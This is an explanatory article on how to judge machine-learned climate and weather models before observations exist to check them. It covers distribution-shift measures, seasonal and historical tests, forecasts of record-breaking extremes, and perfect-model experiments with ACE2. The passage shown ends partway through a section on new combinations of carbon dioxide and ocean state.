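# Trusting machine-learned scientific predictions before there is ground truth

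## Why a climate prediction cannot be checked like a weather forecast

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, and often the ocean, ice and land too, over years to centuries. For most of the field's history, all climate models were based on the equations of physics. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also built climate models from neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches examples of past or simulated weather. These models are attractive mainly because they take less time and energy to run. ACE2, an atmospheric model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, runs about 100 times faster than a physics-based model of the same resolution and uses about 700 times less energy, as Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues report in *ACE2* (2024). People would like to use such models to predict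 the climates of the coming century, which will be warmer than any in the historical record. No observation can yet show whether the models get those climates right.

### One outcome, decades away

A weather forecast can be checked within days. To test NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, started a forecast at every midnight and noon of 2020, a year they had kept out of the training data. They could compare each of the 732 forecasts, which ran for up to 15 days, with a record of the weather that followed. With so many cases, one lucky forecast has little effect on the overall result. Developers can also see where the errors cluster, change the model and test it again on new weather.

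A climate projection for 2080 cannot be checked repeatedly like a weather forecast. Climate is the statistics of weather, usually averaged over 30 years, according to *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. "The climate of 2080" therefore means something like the average over 2065 to 2095, so there will be only one result to check, around the end of the century. That result also depends on future emissions, which nobody knows yet. The glossary defines a "prediction" as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, and a "projection" as a simulated response to an assumed emissions scenario. If actual emissions differ from the scenario, even a perfect model will have given the wrong temperature, and the mismatch would not be evidence against the model.

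Climate scientists describe a similar problem in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a set of interviews for the website Carbon Brief. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office said that developers can evaluate weather models quickly and rigorously, whereas useful climate information concerns futures outside the observational record. William Collins of the University of East Anglia said that "climate represents a future for which we do not have data."

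Weather forecasts stop being accurate after about two weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that a tiny change in its state today leads to quite different weather later. The statistics of the weather in 2080 can still be predictable, because outside influences, called forcings, shift them. Carbon dioxide is a forcing, and in models that simulate only the atmosphere, so is the sea surface temperature that the user supplies. The forced response is the part of a change that the forcing causes. The rest is internal variability, which would occur even if the forcing stayed the same.

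Researchers separate forced change from chance variation by running a model more than once. Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran SHiELD, a physics-based atmospheric model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, twice from 1940 with identical sea temperatures and carbon dioxide but slightly different starting weather. Yearly global air temperature in the two runs agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.97 (1 would be an exact match), so nearly all of its variation was forced. But over ten years, the runs differed by 0.54 millimetres a day per degree Celsius in how tropical rain responds to El Niño, the recurrent warming of the Pacific. ACE2's error against SHiELD on the same measure was 0.48, smaller than the difference between SHiELD's own runs. The real world has only one run, so even in 2095 some of the gap between a projection and the outcome will be due to chance.

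### Physics-based models and reanalysis

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps the equations of motion and heat forward in time. A component called the dynamical core solves those equations for large-scale flow. Many processes are too small for the grid to capture, since a cell may be 100 kilometres wide and a thundercloud only a few. The model represents these processes with parameterizations, which are formulas that estimate, for example, the overall effect of clouds from a cell's average temperature and humidity.

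Most learned models of the atmosphere are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A reanalysis runs a physics-based weather model over a past period and repeatedly corrects it towards the measurements made at the time. The result is a complete global map of the atmosphere, including over the oceans, for every hour since 1940. Neural networks need this complete coverage, which no set of raw observations provides.

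ERA5 is therefore partly a model product, so when a paper calls it "ground truth", the term means the best available estimate. Observations keep its temperatures and winds close to reality, but Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) warn in *AIMIP Phase 1* that observations constrain its surface rainfall and some of its long-term trends poorly. Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues (2025) also left ERA5's radiation fields out of the training data for *Climate in a Bottle* because a known bug had covered them in diagonal stripes.

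### Three kinds of learned model

ACE2 is a step-by-step emulator, a network that replaces the whole physics-based model. It takes a global map of temperature, humidity and wind in eight layers, at a spacing of about 100 kilometres, together with forcings such as sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide. From these it predicts what the map will be six hours later, and the predicted map becomes the input for the next step. An 81-year simulation repeats this about 118,000 times. Watt-Meyer and colleagues also ran the model for 1,000 years under a repeating annual cycle of forcing and found no drift.

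NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that keeps a dynamical core but replaces the parameterizations with a neural network, which estimates the effect of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion in one vertical column of air at a time. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the core so that the training procedure can trace how each weight affects the forecast several days ahead, so the network learns while coupled to the physics. Early versions were fragile, and only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations from different starting dates reached the end. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a later version that stays stable for decades, although its developers still had to train several copies and keep the most stable.

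cBottle, from the chip company Nvidia, has no time steps at all. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators: it learns to remove noise from weather maps, and can then turn pure noise into a plausible new map. A user gives it the month's average sea surface temperature, the day of the year and the hour, and receives a single snapshot of the global atmosphere. Brenowitz and colleagues generated one for every hour from 1940 to 2021, some 700,000 in all, each independent of the others. Such a model cannot drift or blow up, but neither does one of its snapshots lead to the next. Its warming trend came out at only half the observed size. The developers blame the restraints they had put on training to stop the network from memorising the few large events, such as El Niños, in the record.

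All three designs are trained to match weather. ACE2 is trained on forecasts of two steps, or 12 hours, NeuralGCM on forecasts of at most five days, and cBottle on single moments. Henn and colleagues explain that climate statistics emerge only from a very large number of snapshots, and that training directly on those statistics would take too much computing. Developers therefore hope that a model trained to produce realistic weather will also produce a realistic climate. In *AI for Climate Modeling*, a set of slides on Ai2's work, Bretherton writes "Good climate not assured" and notes that many learned forecast models become unstable or inaccurate beyond about two weeks.

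The training signal for climate is very weak. A world that warms by 0.2 kelvin in a decade warms by about 14 millionths of a kelvin in six hours, and an emulator could miss that without any noticeable loss of forecast skill. Kochkov and colleagues regard their decades-long simulations as strong evidence that learning short-term weather is a good way to learn climate, and this view is defensible for the present climate. But they concede that processes that affect weather only subtly but climate greatly, such as the response of clouds to warming, will probably need other training methods.

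Developers make up for some of this by training several copies of a model and keeping the best one. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained ACE2 on SHiELD output four times, changing only the random initial weights, and one of the four copies reproduced the historical series of global temperature and moisture much worse than the rest. They ran five-year simulations with each copy and kept the one with the smallest average errors. This is sensible, but it selects for accuracy on the climate of the past 80 years, and copies that are equally accurate there may still give different predictions for a warmer climate.

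### Emulating a model and emulating observations

Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained one version of their model on SHiELD and another on ERA5. The two perform about equally well over the historical period, each with errors relative to its own reference that are much smaller than the difference between ERA5 and SHiELD. For a warmer world, only the SHiELD version can be checked against its reference, because SHiELD can simulate a warmer climate while ERA5 covers only the past.

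Researchers can check the SHiELD emulator's results for an ocean 4 kelvin warmer by running SHiELD itself with the same warming. In the RealClimate blog post *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) credits much of the success of emulation to the possibility of such comparisons, because users can judge from them how much to trust an emulator. The physics-based model can also supply more training data. For example, Bretherton's team has trained a version of ACE2 on simulations with present, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. Some emulators skip weather and predict average climate directly from emissions. Physics-based simulations are the natural source of training examples for these too, because the historical record contains only one path of emissions.

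Such a comparison can only show that the emulator agrees with SHiELD. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) points out that an emulator of a physics-based model reproduces that model's biases. For example, SHiELD at this resolution does not produce a coherent Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of heavy rain that travels eastward through the tropics every month or two. A perfect emulator of SHiELD would lack it too, and would still pass every test against SHiELD. The ERA5 version of ACE2 does produce the oscillation.

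Training on observations makes an emulator more realistic about the present, but it leaves no reference for a much warmer climate, because there is no ERA5 for a world 4 kelvin warmer. Henn and colleagues say that simulations of such a world have "no definitive ground truth", and Watt-Meyer and colleagues do not expect ACE2, which was trained on the last 80 years, to respond properly to doubled carbon dioxide. A user can still compare the emulator's answer with those of physics-based models, but if they differ, the comparison alone does not show which is wrong. The emulator is more likely to be wrong where physics-based models agree with one another and theory explains why, as with land warming more than ocean, but other disagreements remain unresolved.

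Many models fall in between. cBottle learned from ERA5 and from a few years of output from ICON, a physics-based model with a 5-kilometre grid. Other emulators correct the biases of a physics-based model or add detail to it. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues observe that these emulators are harder to validate, because their output should no longer match that of any physics-based model.

### Correlations and laws

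Emulators may be unreliable in warmer climates because of what they learn from their training examples. According to Gavin Schmidt, they learn correlations and rely on them persisting, whereas a physics-based model applies physical laws. His example is persistence, the old forecaster's rule that the weather in a few hours will be much like the weather now. The rule works most of the time, so an emulator trained on ERA5 learns it. If a researcher suddenly raises the ocean temperature to study the effect of a warmer sea, a physics-based model computes the heat flowing from the water into the air, and the air warms, whereas in the emulator the air temperature tends to stay the same.

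A toy version shows why historical data cannot rule this out. Let T be the air's departure from its normal temperature and S the sea's, and let an emulator compute the next value of T as

aT + bS.

In the historical record, the air temperature over the ocean, T, stays close to the water temperature, S, so any a and b that add up to 1 will forecast about equally well. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives pure persistence, while a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 moves the air a tenth of the way towards the water temperature at each step. Historical forecast scores would hardly separate these two models, but their predictions differ if the sea warms by 4 kelvin. Under pure persistence, the air never warms. Under the second model, it warms by 0.4 kelvin after one step and 0.76 after two, and eventually by 4 kelvin.

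Real emulators are less extreme. The record contains El Niños and decades of gradual warming, and models like ACE2 do respond to sea surface temperature. But the record constrains the strength of that response only for the conditions it contains. A uniformly warmer ocean is out-of-distribution, meaning it lies outside the range and combinations of conditions in the training data. Energy is still conserved there, but a correlation learned from the record may no longer hold. A hybrid model's dynamical core gives it some protection, but its learned part covers clouds, radiation and convection, which strongly affect how the climate responds to warming.

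A possible remedy is to include sea temperatures that vary almost at random in an emulator's training data. Gavin Schmidt mentions results from a workshop he attended which suggest that this helps emulators separate cause from correlation. In the toy example, T and S would then no longer move together, and only one pair of numbers would fit. Real sea temperatures have never varied like this, so the data would have to come from physics-based models run in an unusual way.

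### Physics-based models are unverified too

Physics-based models are fallible too. Their dynamical cores rest on well-established laws, but their parameterizations are approximations that modellers tune by hand to match historical data. Kochkov and colleagues note that many errors have persisted through decades of such work. Clouds are the worst problem, and Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) identifies them as the factor that makes it hard to tell how hot the planet will get. A cloud formula tuned to past data can fail in a warmer climate for much the same reason as a learned one.

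Learned models often simulate the present climate better than physics-based models do. All 22 of NeuralGCM's completed forty-year runs had smaller temperature errors about 1.5 kilometres up than 22 physics-based models given historical sea temperatures. Henn and colleagues found that most learned models in their comparison came closer to ERA5 than the physics-based model they included. The learned models have real skill, though part of their advantage comes from having been trained on ERA5.

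We cannot yet score either physics-based models or machine-learned emulators on their predictions for 2080. There is more reason to trust the physics-based models, because more of their content should hold in any climate and because people can now check their older projections against what happened. Gavin Schmidt argues that "none of these emulators are real climate models yet" because they have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide, cannot simulate an ice age and do not explain why anything changes. His point about carbon dioxide fits the emulators trained on ERA5 well, but it is too sweeping for the versions of ACE2 trained on quadrupled concentrations.

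### The checks, in order

Anyone deciding whether to trust a learned projection must therefore rely on indirect evidence. Tests with known answers are a sensible place to start.

1. Measure how far the climate of interest lies from the training data, and test the model on changes that have already happened. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found that errors grow systematically with that distance.
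2. Test the same method on a warmer climate that a physics-based model has simulated, where a complete answer exists. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with emulators trained only on simulations of 1850 to 2014.
3. Warm the sea surface everywhere by 2 and then 4 kelvin, as the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) does, and see whether the response is plausible.
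4. Check the output against conservation laws and other physical constraints. A model can reproduce its training record and still be physically inconsistent, according to *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026).
5. Find out whether a right answer has the right cause, by removing or freezing one input at a time.
6. Run several simulations, with more than one model if possible, and work out how much of their disagreement is chance. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) sets learned and physics-based models side by side for this purpose.
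7. Keep a record of what the model predicted and what then happened, and use the model only for the purposes that the record supports.

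## Measuring the shift and testing on changes already observed

The first check needs a number for how far the climate of interest lies from the training data. Comparing averages is too crude, because two sets of weather can have the same average and still differ in their extremes, or in which conditions occur together. The Oxford team behind *No Epoch Like the Present* mainly uses the energy distance, which compares the individual members of two samples:

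ED = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are independent random draws from the first sample, Y and Y′ are independent random draws from the second, and E means the average over all such draws. The first term is twice the average gap between members of different samples. The other two terms subtract the average gap within each sample.

Suppose the training data contain two temperatures, 14 and 15 degrees, and the target climate contains 15 and 16. The four gaps between the samples are 1, 2, 0 and 1, which average 1. Two draws from the same sample are equal half of the time and 1 degree apart otherwise, so the average gap within each sample is 0.5. The energy distance is 2(1) − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If both samples contained 14 and 15, the average gap between them would also be 0.5, and the distance would be 2(0.5) − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

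With several variables, researchers rescale them to comparable units and take the straight-line distance between weather states. This can detect new combinations of values even when each variable stays within its old range. For example, suppose the training data has equal numbers of cool, dry days and warm, humid days, while the target climate has equal numbers of cool, humid days and warm, dry days. Temperature is scored 0 for cool and 1 for warm, and humidity 0 for dry and 1 for humid. Neither variable's distribution has changed, so the energy distance for each is 0. For the two together it is 2(1) − 0.707 − 0.707, or about 0.59, because none of the target days has a match in the training data.

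In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. They found that the northward wind and the humidity around the city were each high but within the range of the region's training data. The two had never been so high together, and the flow of moisture they produced was unprecedented there. Checking these inputs one at a time would not have triggered a warning.

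Even two samples from an unchanged climate will differ a little by chance. A permutation test shows whether the measured distance is larger than chance would explain. The researcher pools the two samples, splits the pooled values at random into two equal groups and computes the energy distance between the groups. The p-value is roughly the share of 1,000 such splits that give a distance at least as large as the measured one. In the temperature example, every split of 14, 15, 15 and 16 into two pairs gives a distance of 1. The p-value is therefore 1, and four values are too few to show any shift.

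The Oxford team ran this test on ERA5. They summarised each month from 1979 to 2025 with four global averages (near-surface temperature, rainfall, water vapour and the height of a pressure surface about halfway up the atmosphere by mass) and compared each later period with 1979–1988. The p-values were lower for more recent periods, and two other measures of distance showed the same trend. The p-values are probably too small, because the test treats months as interchangeable but neighbouring months resemble each other, particularly during an El Niño.

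They also measure only confidence that the climate has shifted, which few people doubted. The distance is more useful for a decision about an emulator, since it can be compared with the distances at which the emulator has already succeeded or failed. For 2080, though, the target sample has to come from a physics-based simulation, and errors in that simulation affect the distance.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

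A distance between inputs cannot reveal every kind of shift. An emulator learns a relation between inputs x, such as the present temperature and humidity, and an output y, such as the rain over the next six hours. In an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs take new values or combinations, but the relation stays the same. If the relation itself changes, the same x leads to a different y, and even an emulator that fits its training data perfectly will give wrong answers.

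Carbon dioxide can cause either problem, depending on what the emulator takes as input. More carbon dioxide makes a column of air at a given temperature and humidity send more heat radiation down to the ground. If the emulator does not receive the carbon dioxide concentration, the relation between its inputs and the radiation changes as the concentration rises, and measuring the inputs will not reveal the change. If it does receive the concentration, the relation stays the same and only the inputs shift. The emulator must still have learned the effect of carbon dioxide correctly, which is difficult from a record in which the concentration and sea temperature rose together.

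*No Epoch Like the Present* treats the change of seasons as an input shift, because the laws of physics are the same in January and July. This reasoning holds for a complete description of the atmosphere, but less clearly for a network that receives only a few variables, since rain may depend on those variables differently in a summer thunderstorm than in a winter front.

### Training on one season and testing on another

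The middle latitudes warm far more between winter and summer than they are likely to warm this century. A researcher can therefore train a network on one season and check its predictions for another against ERA5. Similarly, climate scientists already use the retreat of snow each spring to help estimate how much the loss of snow will add to long-term warming.

The Oxford team used 200 small networks of varying size and design to check whether a seasonal test indicates how well a model will handle climate change. Each network predicted a month's rainfall at one grid point from the temperature, water vapour and pressure-surface height there. The team trained one copy of each design on the cool season of all years and tested it on the warm season. They trained a second copy on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025, a shift of about 40 years. In three of four regions, the designs with smaller errors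 on the seasonal test also had smaller errors on the 40-year test.

In the remaining region, the designs responded too similarly to the 40-year shift for the seasonal test to rank them. The team says one can recognise this situation beforehand from the ratio of test error to training error. But computing that ratio for a climate shift requires data from the later climate, which nobody has for 2080. The correlation may also exist partly because a network that fits its training data well tends to do better on every test.

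The larger experiment used ClimSim, a public data set for learned parameterizations that comes from ten simulated years of a US climate model. The team tested seven network designs, including the five best entries in a public competition. They trained each design separately on every combination of four regions and four seasons, from three random starting points each time. This produced 336 networks, and testing each one on the three seasons it had not seen gave 1,008 tests. Because some seasons are harder to predict than others, the team divided each network's error by the error of a network of the same design trained on the test season itself. A ratio of 1 means that the shift did not increase the error.

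The ratio rose with energy distance for all seven designs. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, so distance accounts for at most about 30 per cent of the variation within a design. Distance is useful as a warning but predicts the error in any single case poorly. For instance, networks trained on winter data predicted the heat radiation reaching the ground better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from winter by energy distance. That radiation depends mostly on air temperature and humidity, which are closer to their winter values in spring than in autumn. A user should therefore also measure the distance in the variables that most affect the output of interest.

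The same paper tests a possible remedy on two surface radiation quantities. It starts with a simple physical formula that has 38 adjustable numbers and separate parts for clear and cloudy skies. Trained on summer and tested on the other seasons, the formula lost the least accuracy of all the models, but it was also the least accurate on summer itself. The paper then replaces the formula with four networks, one for each combination of sky condition and radiation type, and gives each network only the physically relevant inputs. This version lost less accuracy across seasons than two ordinary networks with three to four times as many weights, but it was slightly less accurate on the training season. It also requires knowing in advance how to divide the problem, which is easy for clear and cloudy skies but much harder for processes that scientists understand less well.

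Seasonal tests leave out much of climate change. Carbon dioxide differs by only a few per cent between January and July, and ClimSim simulates an unchanging climate, so none of the 1,008 tests involves a long-term rise. The seasons also pass too quickly for the deep ocean or the ice sheets to adjust. The tests evaluate a training method rather than the emulator people will use, which is trained on all four seasons and will have to predict summers hotter than any in its training data.

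### Years after the training period

Learned weather models can also be run on years warmer or colder than those they were trained on. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) did this with AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Pangu-Weather from Huawei. They started a ten-day forecast on every day of 2023, of 1955, which was about 1.4 kelvin colder, and of a simulated 2049, which was about 1.5 kelvin warmer. The models' typical errors in forecasting the weather of 2049 were comparable to those for 2023.

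However, the forecasts did drift, mostly towards the climate of the training data. The AIFS and GraphCast forecasts for 1955 warmed by 0.3 kelvin in ten days. In 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.04 kelvin a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07. Pangu-Weather also cools by 0.03 kelvin a day in the other two years, so only about half of its drift in 2049 can come from the warmer climate. GraphCast kept the right global average temperature in 2049 because too much warming over the tropical oceans cancelled its cooling over land.

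A drift of 0.04 kelvin a day hardly affects a weather forecast, but if it continued at that rate, it would erase the whole 1.5 kelvin in less than six weeks.

All three models' forecasts cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulated 2049 had lost much of its sea ice. Because the models receive no information about sea ice, the relation between their inputs and air temperature changes where open water has replaced ice, and their forecasts return to the temperatures that went with ice.

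Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found a similar bias toward the past climate in forecasts of recent weather. They examined land temperature forecasts for the northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025 from two models, Pangu-Weather, whose training data end in 2017, and Nvidia's FourCastNet, whose training data end in 2015. Nine days ahead, FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.45 kelvin too cold on average and Pangu-Weather's were 0.07 kelvin too cold. Both models produced winters most like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The cold bias was larger for the hottest tenth of temperatures, at 0.91 kelvin in FourCastNet and 0.34 kelvin in Pangu-Weather, and there was little or none for the coldest tenth.

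Some of this bias may have other causes. Pangu-Weather's bias was larger at two days (0.26 kelvin) than at nine, which does not look like a steady drift. The forecasts also started from a US weather analysis, while Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5.

Their test of ACE2 is more relevant to climate projections. They ran it five times starting in 1940 and examined 1996–2010, which its developers had kept out of training. Its winter land temperatures were 0.35 kelvin too cold, again like those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and in the eastern United States they were like those of about 30 years earlier. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that have warmed most. ACE2 had this bias even though it was given the carbon dioxide concentration and the observed sea surface temperature.

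ACE2's training data also include most of the period from 2011 to 2022, which was warmer still. The model was therefore too cold in the middle of its training range. This suggests that its predictions are biased towards the average of the training data, and an emulator would presumably have the same bias in a climate beyond that range. AIMIP instead holds back the decade 2015–2024, so the training data contain no warmer years from after the test period.

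### Record-breaking weather

A warmer climate also brings single events stronger than any before them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5 data for 1979–2017 to define a record for each grid cell and calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records set in 2020. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi (from a team in Shanghai) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

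The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their output had a soft ceiling.

Tandon (2026) interviewed Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University about the study for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. He called the three learned models an "older generation". Each gives a single forecast and is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the local record is 40 degrees and the temperature will reach either 38 or 42 with equal probability. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40. It will be 2 degrees too low on days that reach 42, and a study of broken records looks only at those days.

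HRES computes one possible course of the weather, so it does not average over the possibilities in this way. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of the reported weakness comes from this difference. They are probably right, but it may not be the whole explanation, because HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

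The result also depends on which dataset is used as the truth. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, the three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the same forecasts were measured against ECMWF's operational analysis. HRES had the smallest errors on wind records against both datasets, so the evidence for a real weakness in the learned models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

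Newer learned models produce an ensemble of forecasts, which gives a probability that a record will be broken. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 per cent lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent lower. Between 39 and 45 per cent of records lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to about the same level as WeatherNext 2's, but its Brier score remained worse.

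Those figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. It contains 795,818 heat records for the year and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the two learned ensembles did worse than the physics-based one three days ahead but better three and a half days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles did better by a smaller margin, with Brier scores 10 and 7 per cent lower at three days. About half of the station records were still higher than any member of the learned ensembles predicted.

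Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles at thresholds further beyond the heat record, using a score that covers both the probability and the size of an exceedance. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based one at the record, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations of local year-to-year variation above it.

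The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 28 observed cases were that extreme and the physics-based ensemble lost much of its score by predicting such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ones. For wind, some of the learned ensembles lost their advantage at greater depths and longer lead times, and the smallest of the four never had an advantage.

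Even the older models may contain more information than their raw forecasts show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings once every model was statistically recalibrated in the same way. But Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that this recalibration uses the test data, so a forecaster could not count on the same gain for future records.

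For heat records forecast a few days ahead, newer models have largely closed the gap that Zhang and colleagues reported. The evidence covers a single year and is limited for the most extreme events.

### Storms withheld from training

A local record may not be new to a model trained on global data, because a temperature never recorded in London may be common in Madrid. To find out how a model performs without any such examples, researchers have to remove them from the training data.

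Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet from scratch five times on each of five versions of the 1979–2015 record. The first version was complete. From the second, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. The third, a control, left out the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. The last two each left out the strong storms of one basin, the western Pacific in one version and the North Atlantic in the other.

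The test cases were 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with central pressures below 970 hectopascals. Models trained on the complete or control data forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. Models trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Yet they scored about as well as the others on global weather and storm tracks, so the usual measures of skill would not have revealed the failure.

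Models trained without one ocean's strong storms did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms than models trained without strong storms from any ocean. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not provide this benefit. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two types.

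Dubai's rain fits this pattern. ERA5 puts the peak at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, and the training data for that area had no more than 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50. In their Dubai study, Sun and colleagues attribute these forecasts to heavier storms of the same type elsewhere in the training data, and call this kind of learning translocation. They trained GraphCast further on data with the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area capped at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

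This shows that GraphCast relied on rainfall amounts from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data contained false examples of very moist storms that produced only 30 millimetres of rain. The cyclone experiment is a cleaner test of extrapolation because it removed the strong examples without adding false ones.

Learned models have since become much better at forecasting real cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which forecast the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 with an average lead of a day or more over the leading operational models. It learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones, including strong ones, so its success does not show whether it could forecast a storm stronger than any of them. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share FourCastNet's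 limit because they learn in the same basic way. This remains a conjecture until someone repeats the withholding experiment on those models, which would take a lot of computing because each one has to be retrained from scratch.

### What a pass or a fail justifies

A failure on an observed shift is good reason not to trust a model on a larger shift of the same kind. ACE2's winters in the eastern United States lag by about 30 years even within the range of its training data, so nobody should trust its raw winter temperatures there for a warmer decade. Before rejecting a model, a user should score it against a second reference and check that the score suits the type of forecast, because the ranking of HRES and the learned models reversed depending on these choices. A failure may also be narrow. The versions of FourCastNet that could not forecast the strength of a Category 5 storm were still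 usable for forecasting its track.

Passing a test justifies using a model for the same quantity and lead time, on shifts of the same kind that are no further from the training data than the test was. The results for 2022 are a fair basis for using learned ensembles in heat warnings a few days ahead, preferably alongside a physics-based ensemble. They are much weaker evidence about projections for 2080. A three-day forecast starts from an observed state that already contains the warming of recent decades, and the model only has to preserve it. A climate emulator must itself produce the atmosphere's response to the forcing and sustain it for decades. Passing the seasonal test is a reason to prefer one training method over another, but it gives no estimate of the size of the error in a warmer climate.

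## Testing on climates simulated by a physics-based model

The climate changes observed so far are small compared with those projected for 2080, but physics-based models can simulate much larger ones. A researcher can treat such a model as the real world, train an emulator on part of its output, and compare the emulator's prediction for a different climate with a simulation withheld from training. Climate scientists call this a perfect-model experiment. The researcher knows the correct answer for every variable, place and time, and can rerun the physics-based model to find out how much of a mismatch is due to chance. However, these answers are correct only for the simulated world, not necessarily for the real one.

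The emulator only has to interpolate if the withheld climate falls between climates in the training data. Predicting a climate beyond them requires extrapolation, as would predicting a real climate warmer than any on record.

### ACE2-SOM and a withheld level of carbon dioxide

Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, connected ACE2 to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer of water. The temperature T of the layer follows

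ρch dT/dt = F + Q,

where ρ is the density of water, c its specific heat and h the depth of the layer. F is the heat entering from the atmosphere, which the network predicts, and Q is a fixed term for the heat that ocean currents bring in. Water stores a lot of heat, so the layer warms slowly. An extra 4 watts per square metre would warm a layer 50 metres deep by about 0.6 kelvin in the first year.

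The team ran SHiELD with the same slab ocean at one, two, three and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration until its climate settled. They trained the emulator on 40 years from each of the 1x, 2x and 4x climates and withheld the 3x climate, which tested whether the emulator could interpolate between 2x and 4x.

For comparison, the researchers also ran SHiELD on a coarse 400-kilometre grid. In the 3x climate, the emulator's error in average surface temperature was 74 per cent smaller than the coarse model's, and its error in average rainfall was 70 per cent smaller. Its error in the temperature change between 1x and 3x was only 25 per cent smaller, because the coarse model has similar biases in both climates and they largely cancel. Both models reproduced the pattern of warming with a typical error below 0.6 kelvin. The comparison of temperature changes is more relevant to projections,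 which people mostly use to estimate changes.

The emulator also agreed well with SHiELD on extreme rain, up to the 99.9999th percentile, the daily rainfall that only one value in a million exceeds. In both models, the heaviest rates increased by about 20 per cent between 1x and 3x, or 6 per cent per kelvin of global warming. Clark and colleagues made this comparison after averaging the rain over cells about 400 kilometres wide. On its own 100-kilometre grid, the emulator produced too few of the one-in-a-million events, so the result is less reassuring for local floods.

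### When carbon dioxide and the ocean are out of step

In the training data, each carbon dioxide level came with an ocean that had fully adjusted to it. Two further tests used new combinations, in which carbon dioxide stayed between 1x and 4x, within the trained range, but the ocean had not yet fully adjusted.

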